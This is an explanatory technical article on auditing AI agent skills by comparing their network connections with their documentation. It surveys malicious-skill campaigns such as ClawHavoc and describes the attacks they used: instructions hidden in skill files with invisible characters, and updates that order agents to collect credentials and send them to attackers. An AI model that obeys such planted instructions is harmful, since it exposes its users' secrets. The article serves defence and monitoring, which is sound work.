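# Checking an agent skill's network traffic against its documentation

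## Agent skills and the proposal to check their traffic

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a user's request by taking actions such as reading files, running commands and fetching web pages. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that the agent loads to perform a particular kind of task. Anyone can write a skill, and many people install skills written by strangers. Some of those strangers have been thieves, so security researchers have looked for ways to find out what a skill does once installed. In June 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, proposed that defenders record where an agent connects after someone installs a skill, and treat any destination missing from the skill's documentation as a warning sign.

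### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder that must contain one file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published rules for the format, requires this file to open with a structured block that holds at least a name and a description. The body text that follows has no format restrictions. The skill's author may also add to the folder programs (typically in Python, Bash or JavaScript), reference documents, templates and data files.

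An agent reads SKILL.md as instructions, and a person deciding whether to install the skill reads it as documentation. This double role matters because the check compares the skill's traffic with a text that the skill's own author wrote.

Agents load skills in stages. *Agent Skills*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, uses a skill for handling PDF files as its example. At startup, the agent loads only the skill's name and description. When a user asks for the text of a PDF, the agent reads the body of SKILL.md, and it opens the separate guide to filling in forms only if the task involves a form. If the instructions mention a script, the agent runs it and receives only the output. The model can therefore run a script without seeing its code, which is a good reason to check what the script does on the network rather than rely on the model to notice it.

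Anthropic launched skills on 16 October 2025, according to Red Hat, and made the format an open standard that December. In *Agent Skills*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". Other companies adopted the format quickly, and the installer that the web company Vercel maintains now supports 76 agents.

### Where skills come from and what they can reach

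A skill marketplace is a public catalogue where users find and install skills. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, that people run on their own computers. One command downloads a skill's folder into the agent's workspace, and OpenClaw loads it in the next session. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload a skill. The Hacker News reported that a week-old account was enough in early 2026.

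Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* presents skills.sh as a directory and leaderboard where users browse skills by category and popularity. The installer behind it, which Vercel's *skills* documents, accepts a skill from GitHub, any other git repository or a plain download link, even if no catalogue lists the skill. It puts the skill into the folders of whichever agents the user selects.

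Both installers also have a command that updates all installed skills at once. Red Hat warns that an update can add malicious code to a skill that was harmless when the user first reviewed it, so a check that stops a day after installation would miss such a change.

An installed skill has no account or permissions of its own. Its scripts run with the agent's permissions, which Red Hat notes are often the same as the user's. According to Unit 42, skills run inside the agent process with no isolation between the skill's logic and the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through services where the agent is already logged in. A skill's scripts can also reach credentials such as API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, when a user configures an API key for a skill, OpenClaw places it in the environment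 of its own process for the length of the agent's run, and programs ordinarily inherit such values from the program that started them.

A skill's network access depends on where it runs. On the Claude API, the service developers use to build on Claude, Anthropic gives skills no network access. On claude.ai, they may have full, partial or no access, depending on settings. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a skill has the same access as any other program on the computer. Traffic monitoring is most useful in Claude Code, where a malicious skill can also do the most damage. OpenClaw tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to prefer isolated runs for risky tools. Anthropic tells users to audit every file in a skill and to look for unexpected network calls.

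### What happens when a program contacts a server

Suppose a weather skill needs a forecast from a server called api.weather.example. Computers on the internet reach each other by IP address, which is a number, but people and programs mostly use domain names. So the program first sends a DNS query, which asks the Domain Name System for the name's IP address. It then connects to that address on a particular port, a number that identifies the service (443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic), and sends a request that includes a path, which identifies a page or function on the server. An endpoint is a network destination, given as a domain name or IP address with a port and sometimes a path. A defender can record the query, the connection or both, but a program that already has the IP address connects without a DNS query.

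### The ClawHavoc campaign

*ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026, which found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent did much of the work, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The campaign's skills included 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, and 51 as finance and social-media tools. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's own, to catch users who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional, but in a "Prerequisites" section the attackers claimed that the skill would not work until the user installed something else. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive on GitHub containing a trojan that logged keystrokes. On macOS, the instructions led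 to a page on a public text-sharing site, with a script to copy into the Terminal. That script fetched a second script from a server the attackers controlled, and the second script fetched a program that Koi identified as Atomic macOS Stealer. Criminals rent this program for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, the keys to remote servers, documents, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

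The proposed check would have worked only in part. It would have allowed connections to the GitHub page and the text-sharing site, because the documentation had to send people there for the trick to work. A connection to the attackers' server would have stood out because the documentation did not mention it, although even a prompt alarm would have come while the theft was under way. The scripts also reached that server by its bare IP address, so a log of DNS queries alone would have missed the connection. It is unclear who ran the script. Koi describes a user who pastes it into the Terminal, whereas Unit 42 describes instructions that the agent itself carried out. If a user pasted it, the connection came from a program that the agent never started, and a monitor that watches only the agent's programs would have missed it.

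I would centre the argument for monitoring on three of the six skills outside the main campaign, rather than on the 335 within it. One of the three, a supposed weather tool called rankaj, read the agent's credentials file and sent the contents to webhook.site, a public service that collects whatever anyone sends to it. An honest weather tool has no reason to do that. The other two offered searches of the betting site Polymarket. Their search code appeared to work, but a single line in the middle of it contacted the attackers' server during an ordinary search and gave the attackers access to the machine. Koi points out that reviewers often concentrate on installation steps and obvious entry points, which this code avoided. Checking the traffic would have exposed the connection even if a hurried reading of the code missed it.

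By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. That was more than in the first audit but a smaller share, at under 8 per cent compared with 12 per cent. Bitdefender, another security company, put the share at about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, and Unit 42 repeats that figure. These figures come from different samples on different dates, so they do not show a trend. Koi sells security products and has an interest in reporting large numbers, but other sources also report the campaign. Antiy, another security firm, analyses the same mass uploads in *ClawHavoc*, and The Hacker News cites a separate report from OpenSourceMalware.

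OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by adding a reporting button, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that more than three users had reported. The marketplace also added automated scanning with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and a scanner called ClawScan. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

### What Unit 42 recommended

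The report on those five skills makes the recommendation in a few sentences of its conclusion. Unit 42 first asks organisations to verify who published a skill and to audit its source files line by line. It then says that monitoring outbound traffic after installation can identify communication with undocumented endpoints, and recommends checking all external connections against the documentation. It describes any discrepancies as "observable indicators of risk."

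Unit 42 is careful to call an undocumented connection an indicator of risk, which is a reason to look further, and does not claim that it proves malice. Its stated aim, that a skill's behaviour "aligns strictly with its stated technical specifications", is less carefully worded, because SKILL.md need not contain technical specifications, let alone a complete list of servers.

The larger gap is that Unit 42 reports no trial of the check, though it introduces the advice with the words "our research indicates". It gives no detection rate (the share of malicious skills that the check would flag) and no false-alarm rate (the share of harmless skills that it would flag). The false-alarm rate matters because harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones. Koi's February count included 824 malicious skills and roughly 9,900 others. If the check flagged all 824 and also one in ten of the others (an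 invented rate, since Unit 42 gives none), it would raise about 990 false alarms, more than half of all its flags. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, and the report ends with a list of them that includes one from Koi.

More than one vendor uses the underlying idea. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* asks publishers for accurate metadata partly because it helps automated scans detect mismatches between declared and observed behaviour. Unit 42 applies the same idea to network destinations and leaves defenders to work out the procedure.

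### The steps of the check

In practice the check needs five steps, here with the weather skill from above as the example.

1. Declare. The skill's documentation names the endpoints that the skill contacts. For the weather skill this is api.weather.example.
2. Record. While the agent uses the skill, a monitor logs the DNS queries and connections that leave the machine. Suppose that the log shows api.weather.example, the server of the company that provides the agent's language model, and webhook.site.
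3. Attribute. The defender decides which of these connections the skill caused. The agent contacts its model provider whichever skill is loaded, so that connection drops out.
4. Compare. The defender sets the remaining endpoints against the documented ones. The forecast server matches, and webhook.site is a discrepancy.
5. Investigate. Someone finds out what the skill sent to webhook.site and why, and decides whether to keep the skill, block the connection or remove the skill and replace every credential that it could have read.

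## What a skill's documentation says about its connections

The comparison starts from the documented set (D), the endpoints that a skill is documented to contact. The skill format has no field for these endpoints, so a defender has to assemble D from whatever the author chose to write. An author can publish a skill without mentioning the network at all.

### Which files count

A skill's author can mention a server anywhere in the folder, such as in SKILL.md, a reference document, a settings file or a script's code. D should include only the endpoints that a person could learn about by reading the documentation before installing the skill. The documentation includes the description and body of SKILL.md and the reference documents that SKILL.md points to, but not the scripts.

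Addresses that appear only in a skill's code don't count as documentation, though this may seem harsh on honest authors, since anyone can open a script and read it. If they did count, malware could pass the check just by having its server's address in its code. The two Polymarket skills that Koi found had the attackers' server in their search code, so the server would have been added to D and the check would have let the connection pass.

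The addresses in the scripts still belong on a separate list. If a script contains a server address that SKILL.md never mentions, the defender has found a likely discrepancy before running anything. VirusTotal (2026) offers a tool that can help with this list. It uses a language model to read an OpenClaw skill, starting with SKILL.md and then the scripts it refers to, and summarise what the skill does, including its network operations. The tool is meant to describe what the skill does rather than what it claims to do, so its summary cannot replace D, which records those claims.

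A reviewer who opens only the files that SKILL.md refers to can miss some scripts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of skills with a setup script that no other file in the skill mentions. The script makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration.

Pages outside the folder should not count towards D, because whoever controls them can change them after the review. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, the security firm AIR relied on this in a test skill whose instructions pointed to an outside page the firm controlled.

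### Extracting the endpoints

Much of the extraction is pattern matching. A program searches the text for web addresses, domain names and IP addresses, and a person sorts the results. The sorting takes some care. The endings .md, .py and .sh belong to Moldova, Paraguay and Saint Helena, so a simple pattern will report SKILL.md, extract.py and run.sh as domain names. (The marketplace skills.sh really is one.)

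Some addresses in the prose are links to licences, tutorials or the author's home page, which the agent may never open. An author may also name a service without giving its address. If SKILL.md mentions "the GitHub API", the defender has to look up which domains GitHub uses. Sometimes the service isn't named either. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes an example skill that summarises a proposed code change by running `gh pr diff`. This command fetches data from GitHub, but no GitHub address appears in the skill.

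Pattern matching finds addresses written out in full in scripts and settings files, but it misses those that a script assembles as it runs or reads from a setting on the user's machine. A script that depends on an outside software library may download the library from a package registry, even if the registry's address appears nowhere in the folder. Dependencies are common; Pandey and colleagues found them declared in 2,871 of the 6,309 marketplace listings they scanned.

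For the weather skill, the sorting might look like this.

| Where the text stands | What the author wrote | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| A field at the top of SKILL.md | "Requires internet access" | Adds nothing, because the text names no endpoint |
| Body of SKILL.md | "The script requests the forecast from api.weather.example" | Adds api.weather.example to D |
| Body of SKILL.md | A link to an article on reading pressure charts | Leaves it out, unless the instructions tell the agent to open it |
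| Script | A request to api.weather.example | Nothing more, because the server is already in D |
| Script | A request to stats.weather.example | Puts it on the separate list and asks the author about it |

A language model could do this sorting faster than a person, but an attacker can plant instructions for it in the skill as easily as for the agent. A person should at least confirm every entry that the model adds to D, since a wrong entry can suppress a real alarm, while a missing one only causes an extra alarm.

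### Text that the agent reads and the reviewer does not see

The procedure so far assumes that the reviewer and the agent read the same text, but an attacker can hide text from the reviewer. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that are invisible on screen. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* shows how someone could use them to hide instructions in a real skill from OpenAI. Some models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok, are known to follow such instructions. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is part of a series for which the company analysed 35,878 skills.

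There are less exotic ways for the two texts to differ. A marketplace page that displays SKILL.md as formatted text will usually leave out any comments in the file, while an agent that opens the raw file may receive them. In Claude Code, an author can also put a command on a line of SKILL.md, and the program runs the command and replaces the line with its output before the model receives the text. The reviewer reads the command and the model reads the result. (Anthropic has switched this off on users' own machines for skills that Claude Code downloads from a claude.ai account.)

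The defender should therefore extract addresses from the raw file and search it for invisible characters. An endpoint that appears only in hidden text does not belong in D, because nobody disclosed it to the user. A hidden endpoint is also a reason to reject the skill outright, since an honest author has no reason to hide a server's address. Claude Code refuses skill names that contain zero-width spaces or characters that change text direction, but an attacker can still hide an instruction in the body of a skill with an ordinary name.

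### The six fields of the specification

A list of endpoints would naturally go in the frontmatter, the structured block at the top of SKILL.md. Agent Skills defines six frontmatter fields.

| Field | Required | What the author puts there | Value for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | An identifier of up to 64 characters | None |
| `description` | Yes | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it | May name a service, but need not |
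| `license` | No | A licence, or the name of a licence file | None |
| `compatibility` | No | Up to 500 characters of free text on what the skill needs in order to run | May show that the skill needs the network, seldom which servers |
| `metadata` | No | Any further names and values the author likes | Could hold a list of endpoints, but the specification defines no entry for one |
| `allowed-tools` | No | Tools that the agent may use without asking | Lists tools, not destinations |

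The `compatibility` field comes closest to a network declaration. One of the specification's examples reads "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet", which could describe either a legitimate weather tool or one that posts credentials to webhook.site. Most skills do not need the field, according to the specification. Claude Code accepts the field but ignores it.

In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field lists tools that the agent can use without asking the user, until the user sends the next message. It does not limit the skill to those tools. Every other tool remains available, subject to the user's ordinary permission settings, so a skill that lists only a file-reading tool can still direct the agent to run a script that connects to any server. The specification marks the field as experimental, and support varies even within one company. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report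 in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read the field.

Even the entries that concern the network give little information about endpoints. The pull-request skill pre-approves every command that begins with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, so a defender can infer that the skill connects to GitHub. If the author had pre-approved `curl`, a general program for fetching and sending data, the defender could not have inferred any endpoint from the entry.

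### The case that monitoring lacks a standard to compare with

Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences regard monitoring a skill's traffic as the main defence against data theft by skills, but argue that its effectiveness is "limited by the absence of a formal behavioral specification." To separate theft from legitimate transfers, a monitor needs a specification of what the skill should do. The skill format doesn't require one, and a one-paragraph description in ordinary language is not precise enough to check anything against. The monitor has to fall back on rules of thumb, which will raise false alarms for any skill that uses the network widely.

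They also put the point in terms of sets. Let A be all the actions open to the agent, and let Dᵢ be the actions that skill i declares in its description and optional fields. (Dᵢ is broader than D because it includes file access and commands as well as endpoints.) A skill can direct the agent to do anything in A. The specification does not require Dᵢ to be complete, or require the agent's software to keep within it. Each installed skill i can therefore direct the agent to take any action in A that the skill has not declared, a set written A \ Dᵢ.

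One of Li and colleagues' cases is a test by Mitiga Labs, a security research group, which published a skill on skills.sh in February 2026 and presented it as a testing utility. Once a developer installed it, the skill sent all of the developer's project code to an outside server. This took four interactions with the user and left the audit log empty. Li and colleagues conclude that detection would have required a reference for the skill's expected file access and network activity.

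I think the argument is right about monitoring in general but too pessimistic about this check, which needs only a list of servers, not a theory of the skill's proper behaviour. If a testing utility's documentation mentions no server, D is empty, and any connection the monitor can link to the skill is a discrepancy. The argument is much stronger for a skill that researches topics on the web, which may have good reason to contact thousands of sites that its author could never list.

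It also matters when the documentation doesn't mention any connections. An empty D may mean that the skill contacts nothing, or that the author did not think to mention the network. The defender cannot tell which, because the documentation has no field for stating whether the skill uses the network.

### What authors declare in practice

Pandey and colleagues measured how skill authors use the one field that resembles a permission list. Three of the paper's five authors work at Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner used in the study. Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, they scanned 6,309 listings, 3,947 from the skillsmp marketplace and 2,362 from ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those nobody installs, so the results describe this sample and are not rates for either marketplace.

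A language model read every file in each skill and recorded what the skill appeared able to do. It found evidence of network access in 31 per cent of the listings. Half could run shell (terminal) commands, and 13 per cent could read credentials. The researchers then compared these capabilities with the `allowed-tools` field, using the five classes of capability that the field can express, which do not include reading credentials.

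Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable frontmatter (12.7 per cent) declared any tools. The comparison below covers those 770.

| Declaration compared with the skill's contents | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 166 | 22% |
| Only left out capabilities that the skill had | 300 | 39% |
| Only listed capabilities that the skill lacked | 147 | 19% |
| Did both | 157 | 20% |

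The second and fourth rows add up to 457 listings, or 59 per cent, that understated what the skill could do. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access, and they tended to list file reading unnecessarily. ClawHub's authors filled in the field nearly twice as often as skillsmp's (17.7 per cent against 9.9), but 88 per cent of their declarations understated the skill, compared with 31 per cent on skillsmp. When the researchers ran the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing programs, they saw 91 of the skills with declarations use a capability that the field could have expressed, and 54 of those used one that their author had not declared.

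"Understated" is slightly unfair in some cases, because an author who leaves a tool off the list has not denied using it. The agent may then have to ask the user before using the tool, which is the cautious choice, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts stay in place. The study also compared kinds of capability, not servers, so a skill whose body text describes its server in detail would still count as understated if the author had not listed a tool with network access. The check depends on how often honest authors name their servers somewhere in SKILL.md, which the study did not measure.

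The finding that seven in eight skill authors leave the field blank is solid because it requires only counting. The 31 and 59 per cent figures depend on a model's judgement of each skill. The paper discloses that no third party has evaluated the scanner and that there were no independent labels to test it against. The scan reports are also unreleased, so I would treat both percentages as one company's estimates.

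Even as estimates, these figures help with the objection from Li and colleagues. If roughly 31 per cent of skills have code or instructions that use the network, then roughly 69 per cent show no sign of it, and for those an empty D is probably correct. Any connection the monitor could link to one of those skills would deserve attention. However, half of all the listings can run shell commands, which can reach the network even when the skill's files contain no sign of it.

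### Proposals for a proper declaration

If authors had to list their endpoints, most of the extraction work would disappear. Pandey and colleagues count four separate proposals in the standard's own repository for fields that would declare permissions, credentials and the like. The most concrete format for endpoints is OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, from a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software. Under this format, the weather skill's author would write:

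```yaml
permissions:
  network:
    allow:
      - api.weather.example
    deny: "*"
```

The asterisk stands for every destination, so the skill may contact only the forecast server. OWASP recommends this default unless an organisation has an explicit policy for exceptions. The defender could copy D directly from the `allow` list, and a firewall could enforce the same list.

A skill with OWASP's `permissions` field in its SKILL.md would work in Claude Code, which ignores frontmatter fields it does not recognise, but claude.ai rejects uploaded skills that contain such fields. Authors could instead list a skill's servers under the `metadata` field, which already accepts any names and values. A marketplace could ask for this entry without waiting for a new version of the standard. Claude Code would not act on the entry, but a monitor could read it.

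*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from the Australian science agency CSIRO and the Australian National University, presents a system that enforces declarations. Each skill must come with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the skill needs. The system checks each action against the manifest, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The researchers tested it on attacks in which a skill file contains harmful instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.3 to 20.7 per cent when the instructions blended in with the rest of the skill, and from 36.7 to 18.0 per cent when they were obvious. The agents used about 25 per cent more tokens, the units of text that models process and that providers charge for. Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before in two of the three agents, and slightly less often in the third.

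Roughly one attack in five still succeeded, perhaps partly because the permissions are broad. SkillGuard's network permissions cover kinds of action, such as interacting with a website or calling an external service. Permission to call an external service would suit the weather skill, but that permission alone doesn't distinguish api.weather.example from webhook.site. Pan and colleagues reach a similar view in their error analysis and call for allowlists, or lists of permitted items, for some high-risk permissions.

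Makers of connected devices have had a standard for describing the connections their products need since 2019. Under Manufacturer Usage Description, published as RFC 8520, a device such as a camera or light bulb gives the local network the web address of a file where the manufacturer lists those connections. The network can turn the file into access rules. The standard assumes that the device has a limited purpose and that some organisation in its supply chain will take responsibility for the description. The first assumption holds for a weather skill but not for a web-research skill. The second is harder to meet on a marketplace where an account only had to be a week old to publish.

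AI systems have also had binding declarations. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, required a formal description of every operation a plugin offered. Li and colleagues know of no other widely used extension mechanism whose declaration limited what an extension could do. They attribute the low uptake of plugins partly to the programming skill needed to write the description. Listing a few domain names is much less work, so I doubt that this problem would keep developers from adopting an `allow` list.

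A likelier problem is that authors would request too much access. Pandey and colleagues note that studies of Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants all found developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Those platforms enforced permissions, so an app could not use what its developer had not requested. Agent skills have no such limit, which is why their authors leave things out of the documentation. If marketplaces began to enforce `allow` lists, many authors would presumably protect themselves with broad entries, and a list that permits every server of a large cloud company is of little use to a monitor.

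Pandey and colleagues would prefer not to rely on skill authors at all. They suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor derive a profile from the skill's files and sign it, though they have not built such a system. This profile could be used for the separate list of addresses found in code. It could not replace D, because an accurate profile of the Polymarket skills would include the attackers' server. Scripts do not count as documentation for the same reason.

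### Which version of the documentation counts

An update can change a skill's text as well as its code, so the defender should build D from the version that a reviewer approved. A campaign on skills.sh that the security company Zenity uncovered in the summer of 2026 shows what can go wrong otherwise.

According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. At first the copies did nothing malicious. Once the copies had many installs, the attackers added instructions telling agents to collect remote server keys, cloud and database credentials and much else, and send it all to the attackers.

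Suppose a defender rebuilt D from the latest text after every update. The skill's instructions now included the order to send the data. If they also included the server's address, the server would have been added to D just as the theft began, and the check would have passed the connection as documented. The same connection would have been a discrepancy if D had still been based on the earlier, harmless text.

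One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. This figure does not measure the number of victims, because one person can install a skill more than once and some installs came before the skills turned malicious. Li and colleagues add that the hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them, but copies survived in other catalogues and on users' machines. Defenders therefore cannot rely on a marketplace to withdraw a skill that has turned malicious.

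The defender freezes the documentation by saving a copy of the whole folder at approval and computing its cryptographic hash, a short value that in practice always changes if anyone alters a single character in any file. If a later hash differs from the saved one, the installed skill is no longer the one the reviewer approved, and someone has to review the changes before D can change.

The defender has to compute and store this hash independently. OWASP's format requires a `content_hash` field, which would reveal tampering by a third party if the author has also signed the file. But an author who publishes a harmful update can include a matching hash and signature.

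When to compute the hash depends on the agent. Claude Code picks up edits to SKILL.md during a session. In terminal sessions, it also checks for changes to skills from the user's claude.ai account about every ten minutes while someone is working. But once the agent invokes a skill, the skill's text stays in the conversation, and Claude Code does not reread the file on later turns. The file on disk can therefore be newer than the instructions the agent is following. A daily hash would miss this difference, so the monitor should record a hash each time the agent invokes a skill.

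Li and colleagues recognise that requiring approval for every update would make skills less convenient, so they suggest asking again only when a change is large enough to matter. For this check, a spelling correction could skip review, but any change to a script or an address would need it. Other changes to the instructions are harder to judge, because a new sentence can send the agent to a new server without containing an address, as the `gh pr diff` example shows. I would therefore let only trivial edits through without review.

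A hash covers only the files in the folder. Li and colleagues point out that AIR's test skill would have kept the same hash throughout, because the harmful instructions were on an outside page. The library code that a skill runs can also change while the hash stays the same. In the Metano sample, 2,830 of the 2,871 listings with dependencies had at least one that the author had not fixed to a particular version. The frozen text is still useful in both cases, because D will not include any new server that the skill contacts as a result.

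## Recording the agent's DNS queries and outbound connections

The observed set (O) can contain only what a defender records. A defender can record traffic on the machine where the agent runs, at the DNS resolver that answers the machine's queries, or at a firewall or web proxy that outbound traffic passes through. The recorded fields differ considerably by location, and generally only a sensor on the machine records which program made a connection.

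### One request and the records it leaves

Suppose the weather skill's Python script requests `https://api.weather.example/v1/forecast?city=Oslo`. The operating system sends a DNS query to a resolver, a server that looks up the address for it, and receives 203.0.113.20. The script connects to that address on port 443 and begins a TLS handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. The first message of the handshake, the ClientHello, normally contains the name api.weather.example unencrypted, so that a server hosting many sites can present the right certificate. The script then sends the request, including the path, in encrypted form.

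The table assumes that the company's proxy sits in the path of the traffic and that the script does nothing special to use it.

| Recording point | Record of the forecast request | Names the program? |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver log | 10.2.0.15 asked for the address of api.weather.example | No |
| Sysmon event 22 (Windows) | python.exe, process 5608, user anna, looked up api.weather.example, result 203.0.113.20 | Yes |
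| Sysmon event 3 (Windows) | python.exe, process 5608, user anna, TCP from 10.2.0.15:51544 to 203.0.113.20:443 | Yes |
| eBPF sensor (Linux) | python3, process 5608, user anna, connected to 203.0.113.20:443 | Yes |
| Network extension (macOS) | python3, outbound flow to 203.0.113.20:443 | Yes |
| Flow log | 10.2.0.15:51544 to 203.0.113.20:443, TCP, 22 packets, 6,840 bytes, allowed | No |
| Proxy without decryption | 10.2.0.15 to api.weather.example:443, 6,840 bytes | No |
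| Proxy with decryption | 10.2.0.15, GET `https://api.weather.example/v1/forecast?city=Oslo`, status 200 | No |

Many companies instead give programs the proxy's address and require them to send web requests there. The script connects to the proxy and sends it a request for api.weather.example, and the proxy does the DNS lookup. The machine's sensor and the flow log record only the connection to the proxy, so every skill appears to contact the same server. A defender on such a network needs the proxy's own log, which is the only one that records the destination.

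### DNS resolver logs

Most machines on an office network send their queries to a resolver the organisation runs or rents. Logging queries at the resolver needs no software on users' machines and covers every operating system. For Windows DNS servers, the log fields Microsoft lists include the name queried, the record type, the client's address and port, and how long the request took.

The DNS server's log doesn't record which program sent a query, so the weather script, browser and mail program on one laptop all appear as 10.2.0.15. Sometimes the laptop's address is missing too, because a router has forwarded the query under its own address. Microsoft notes that for recursive requests, where the server finds the answer on the client's behalf, the address field typically contains the reporting server's own address.

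A Windows DNS server may also log less than its administrator assumes. By default, Windows logs changes to the server's settings and records, but the administrator has to switch on logging for ordinary lookups, according to *Collect logs from Windows DNS Server* by NXLog, a company that makes log-collection software.

### Sensors on the machine

A sensor on the machine gets its information from the operating system, which tracks which process made each request. Security vendors call this program an endpoint sensor, where "endpoint" means the user's machine, not a network destination.

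Sysmon is a monitoring tool that now comes with Windows, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*. It logs each kind of activity under its own event number. Event 22 records DNS queries. EventSentry's *Event ID 22* lists its fields as the time, the process, the name queried, the status and results of the lookup, the program's file path and the user. Of the Windows DNS logs that NXLog compares, only Sysmon's records which program made the query. Event 3 records connections. According to EventSentry's *Event ID 3*, its fields include the process, its path, the user, the protocol, the addresses and ports at both ends, and whether the machine initiated the connection.

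Sysmon has to be configured to record both events. Microsoft leaves event 3 off by default because of its volume, and NXLog says that Sysmon does not log DNS queries by default either. Elastic's *Sysmon Event ID 22* warns that collecting Sysmon events without a tailored configuration produces a great deal of data. It is safer to record every program and then exclude particular ones that are well understood and generate many events than to record only the programs that skills commonly run, such as Python and Node.js. If a skill downloaded a new program, as the ClawHavoc skills did, the narrower configuration would not record that program's connections.

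The file path is less informative for a script than for an ordinary program, because every Python script appears as python.exe. When a process starts, Sysmon writes event 1, which records the full command line and the parent process. All three events include the same unique process identifier, so a defender can trace a connection to the script that made it, the first step in attributing the connection to a skill. A product that only inventories skills, like the one in Cato Networks' *Monitoring Skills Used by Claude Coding Agents*, can show which skills people use but not where a skill's scripts connect.

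Sysmon does not capture lookups by nslookup, a common diagnostic tool, and may also miss lookups by programs with their own DNS code. It collects DNS events through a Windows tracing system that NXLog describes as "best effort", with no guarantee of capturing everything, so the absence of an event 22 does not prove that no lookup took place.

The hostname field in event 3 can also be misleading. Sysmon fills it by reverse lookup, using the name registered to the IP address, so a server rented from Amazon may appear under an Amazon name. To find the name the script used, the defender looks for an event 22 that comes from the same process and includes the same address in its results.

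Log-processing software can add errors. In NXLog's published sample of an event 22, the original message records a successful lookup that returned an address, but the fields extracted from it contain an error code and no address. The mismatch may be a mistake in the documentation, but a defender should still compare a few processed records with the originals before relying on the processed versions.

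On Linux, many sensors use eBPF, a kernel feature that runs small monitoring programs when chosen events occur. Such a program can run whenever a process opens a connection and record the process, command, user, container, and destination address and port. A process gives the kernel an IP address when it connects, so the record has no domain name unless the sensor also reads the DNS traffic. Some sensors also attach to an encryption library and copy requests before the library encrypts them. This works only for supported libraries, and Go programs usually include their own encryption code. Installing an eBPF sensor requires administrator rights, and the sensor can drop events on a very busy machine.

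Researchers who test skills in containers have used older tools. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tcpdump to capture packets and strace to record system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also used strace. Strace slows programs considerably, which matters less in a short test than on a working laptop.

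On macOS, a security product can use two interfaces in Apple's Network Extension framework. The content filter interface gives it each new connection's destination and a token that identifies the process, and lets it allow or block the connection. The DNS proxy interface gives it the machine's DNS queries. The content filter receives a hostname only if the program connected through Apple's higher-level networking functions. A Python script normally uses the lower-level ones, so the filter gets an address and the defender again needs the DNS record to find the hostname. The user or the organisation's device-management system must approve the product's extension before it runs.

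Malware that gains administrator rights can disable any of these sensors. Sysmon records when its own service stops, and Microsoft says an unexpected stop can indicate tampering. The machine should send its events to another system promptly so an attacker cannot delete the only copy.

### Firewall and flow logs

A firewall or cloud network can keep a flow log, with one line for each connection, or one every few minutes for a long connection. A line typically contains the addresses and ports at both ends, the protocol, the numbers of packets and bytes, the start and end times, and whether the firewall allowed the traffic. It doesn't show which process made the connection and usually doesn't include the domain name, although many newer firewalls add the name from the TLS ClientHello.

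These flow logs provide a check on the others. Even a program that bypasses the operating system's DNS functions must send packets across the edge of the network to reach an outside server. If the flow log contains a connection that the machine's sensor did not record, the sensor has a gap or someone has disabled it. The byte counts also help identify suspicious uploads. A forecast request sends perhaps a thousand bytes, so a 40-megabyte upload from a weather skill warrants investigation.

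A firewall logs only the traffic that passes through it. A laptop on home Wi-Fi will not appear in the office log unless it connects through the company's private network. Some routers examine only a sample of packets and can miss a short connection.

### Web proxies

A web proxy relays requests between users' machines and outside servers. If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, its log usually contains the client's address, the server's name and port, the time, the amount of data, and the user's account if the proxy requires a login. It does not contain the path or anything else inside the encrypted request.

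When the weather script connects to api.weather.example, a decrypting proxy intercepts the connection and presents its own certificate for that domain. The script accepts the certificate because it is signed with the proxy's root certificate, which the organisation has configured the machine to trust. The proxy decrypts the request, logs it, encrypts it again and passes it to the real server. The log can then include the full URL, the response code and the content.

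The full URL matters when many users publish files under the same domain. ClawHavoc's victims downloaded an archive from GitHub, which also hosts millions of legitimate projects. A reviewer needs the path to tell that download from a legitimate one, because both appear as github.com in a log that records only domain names.

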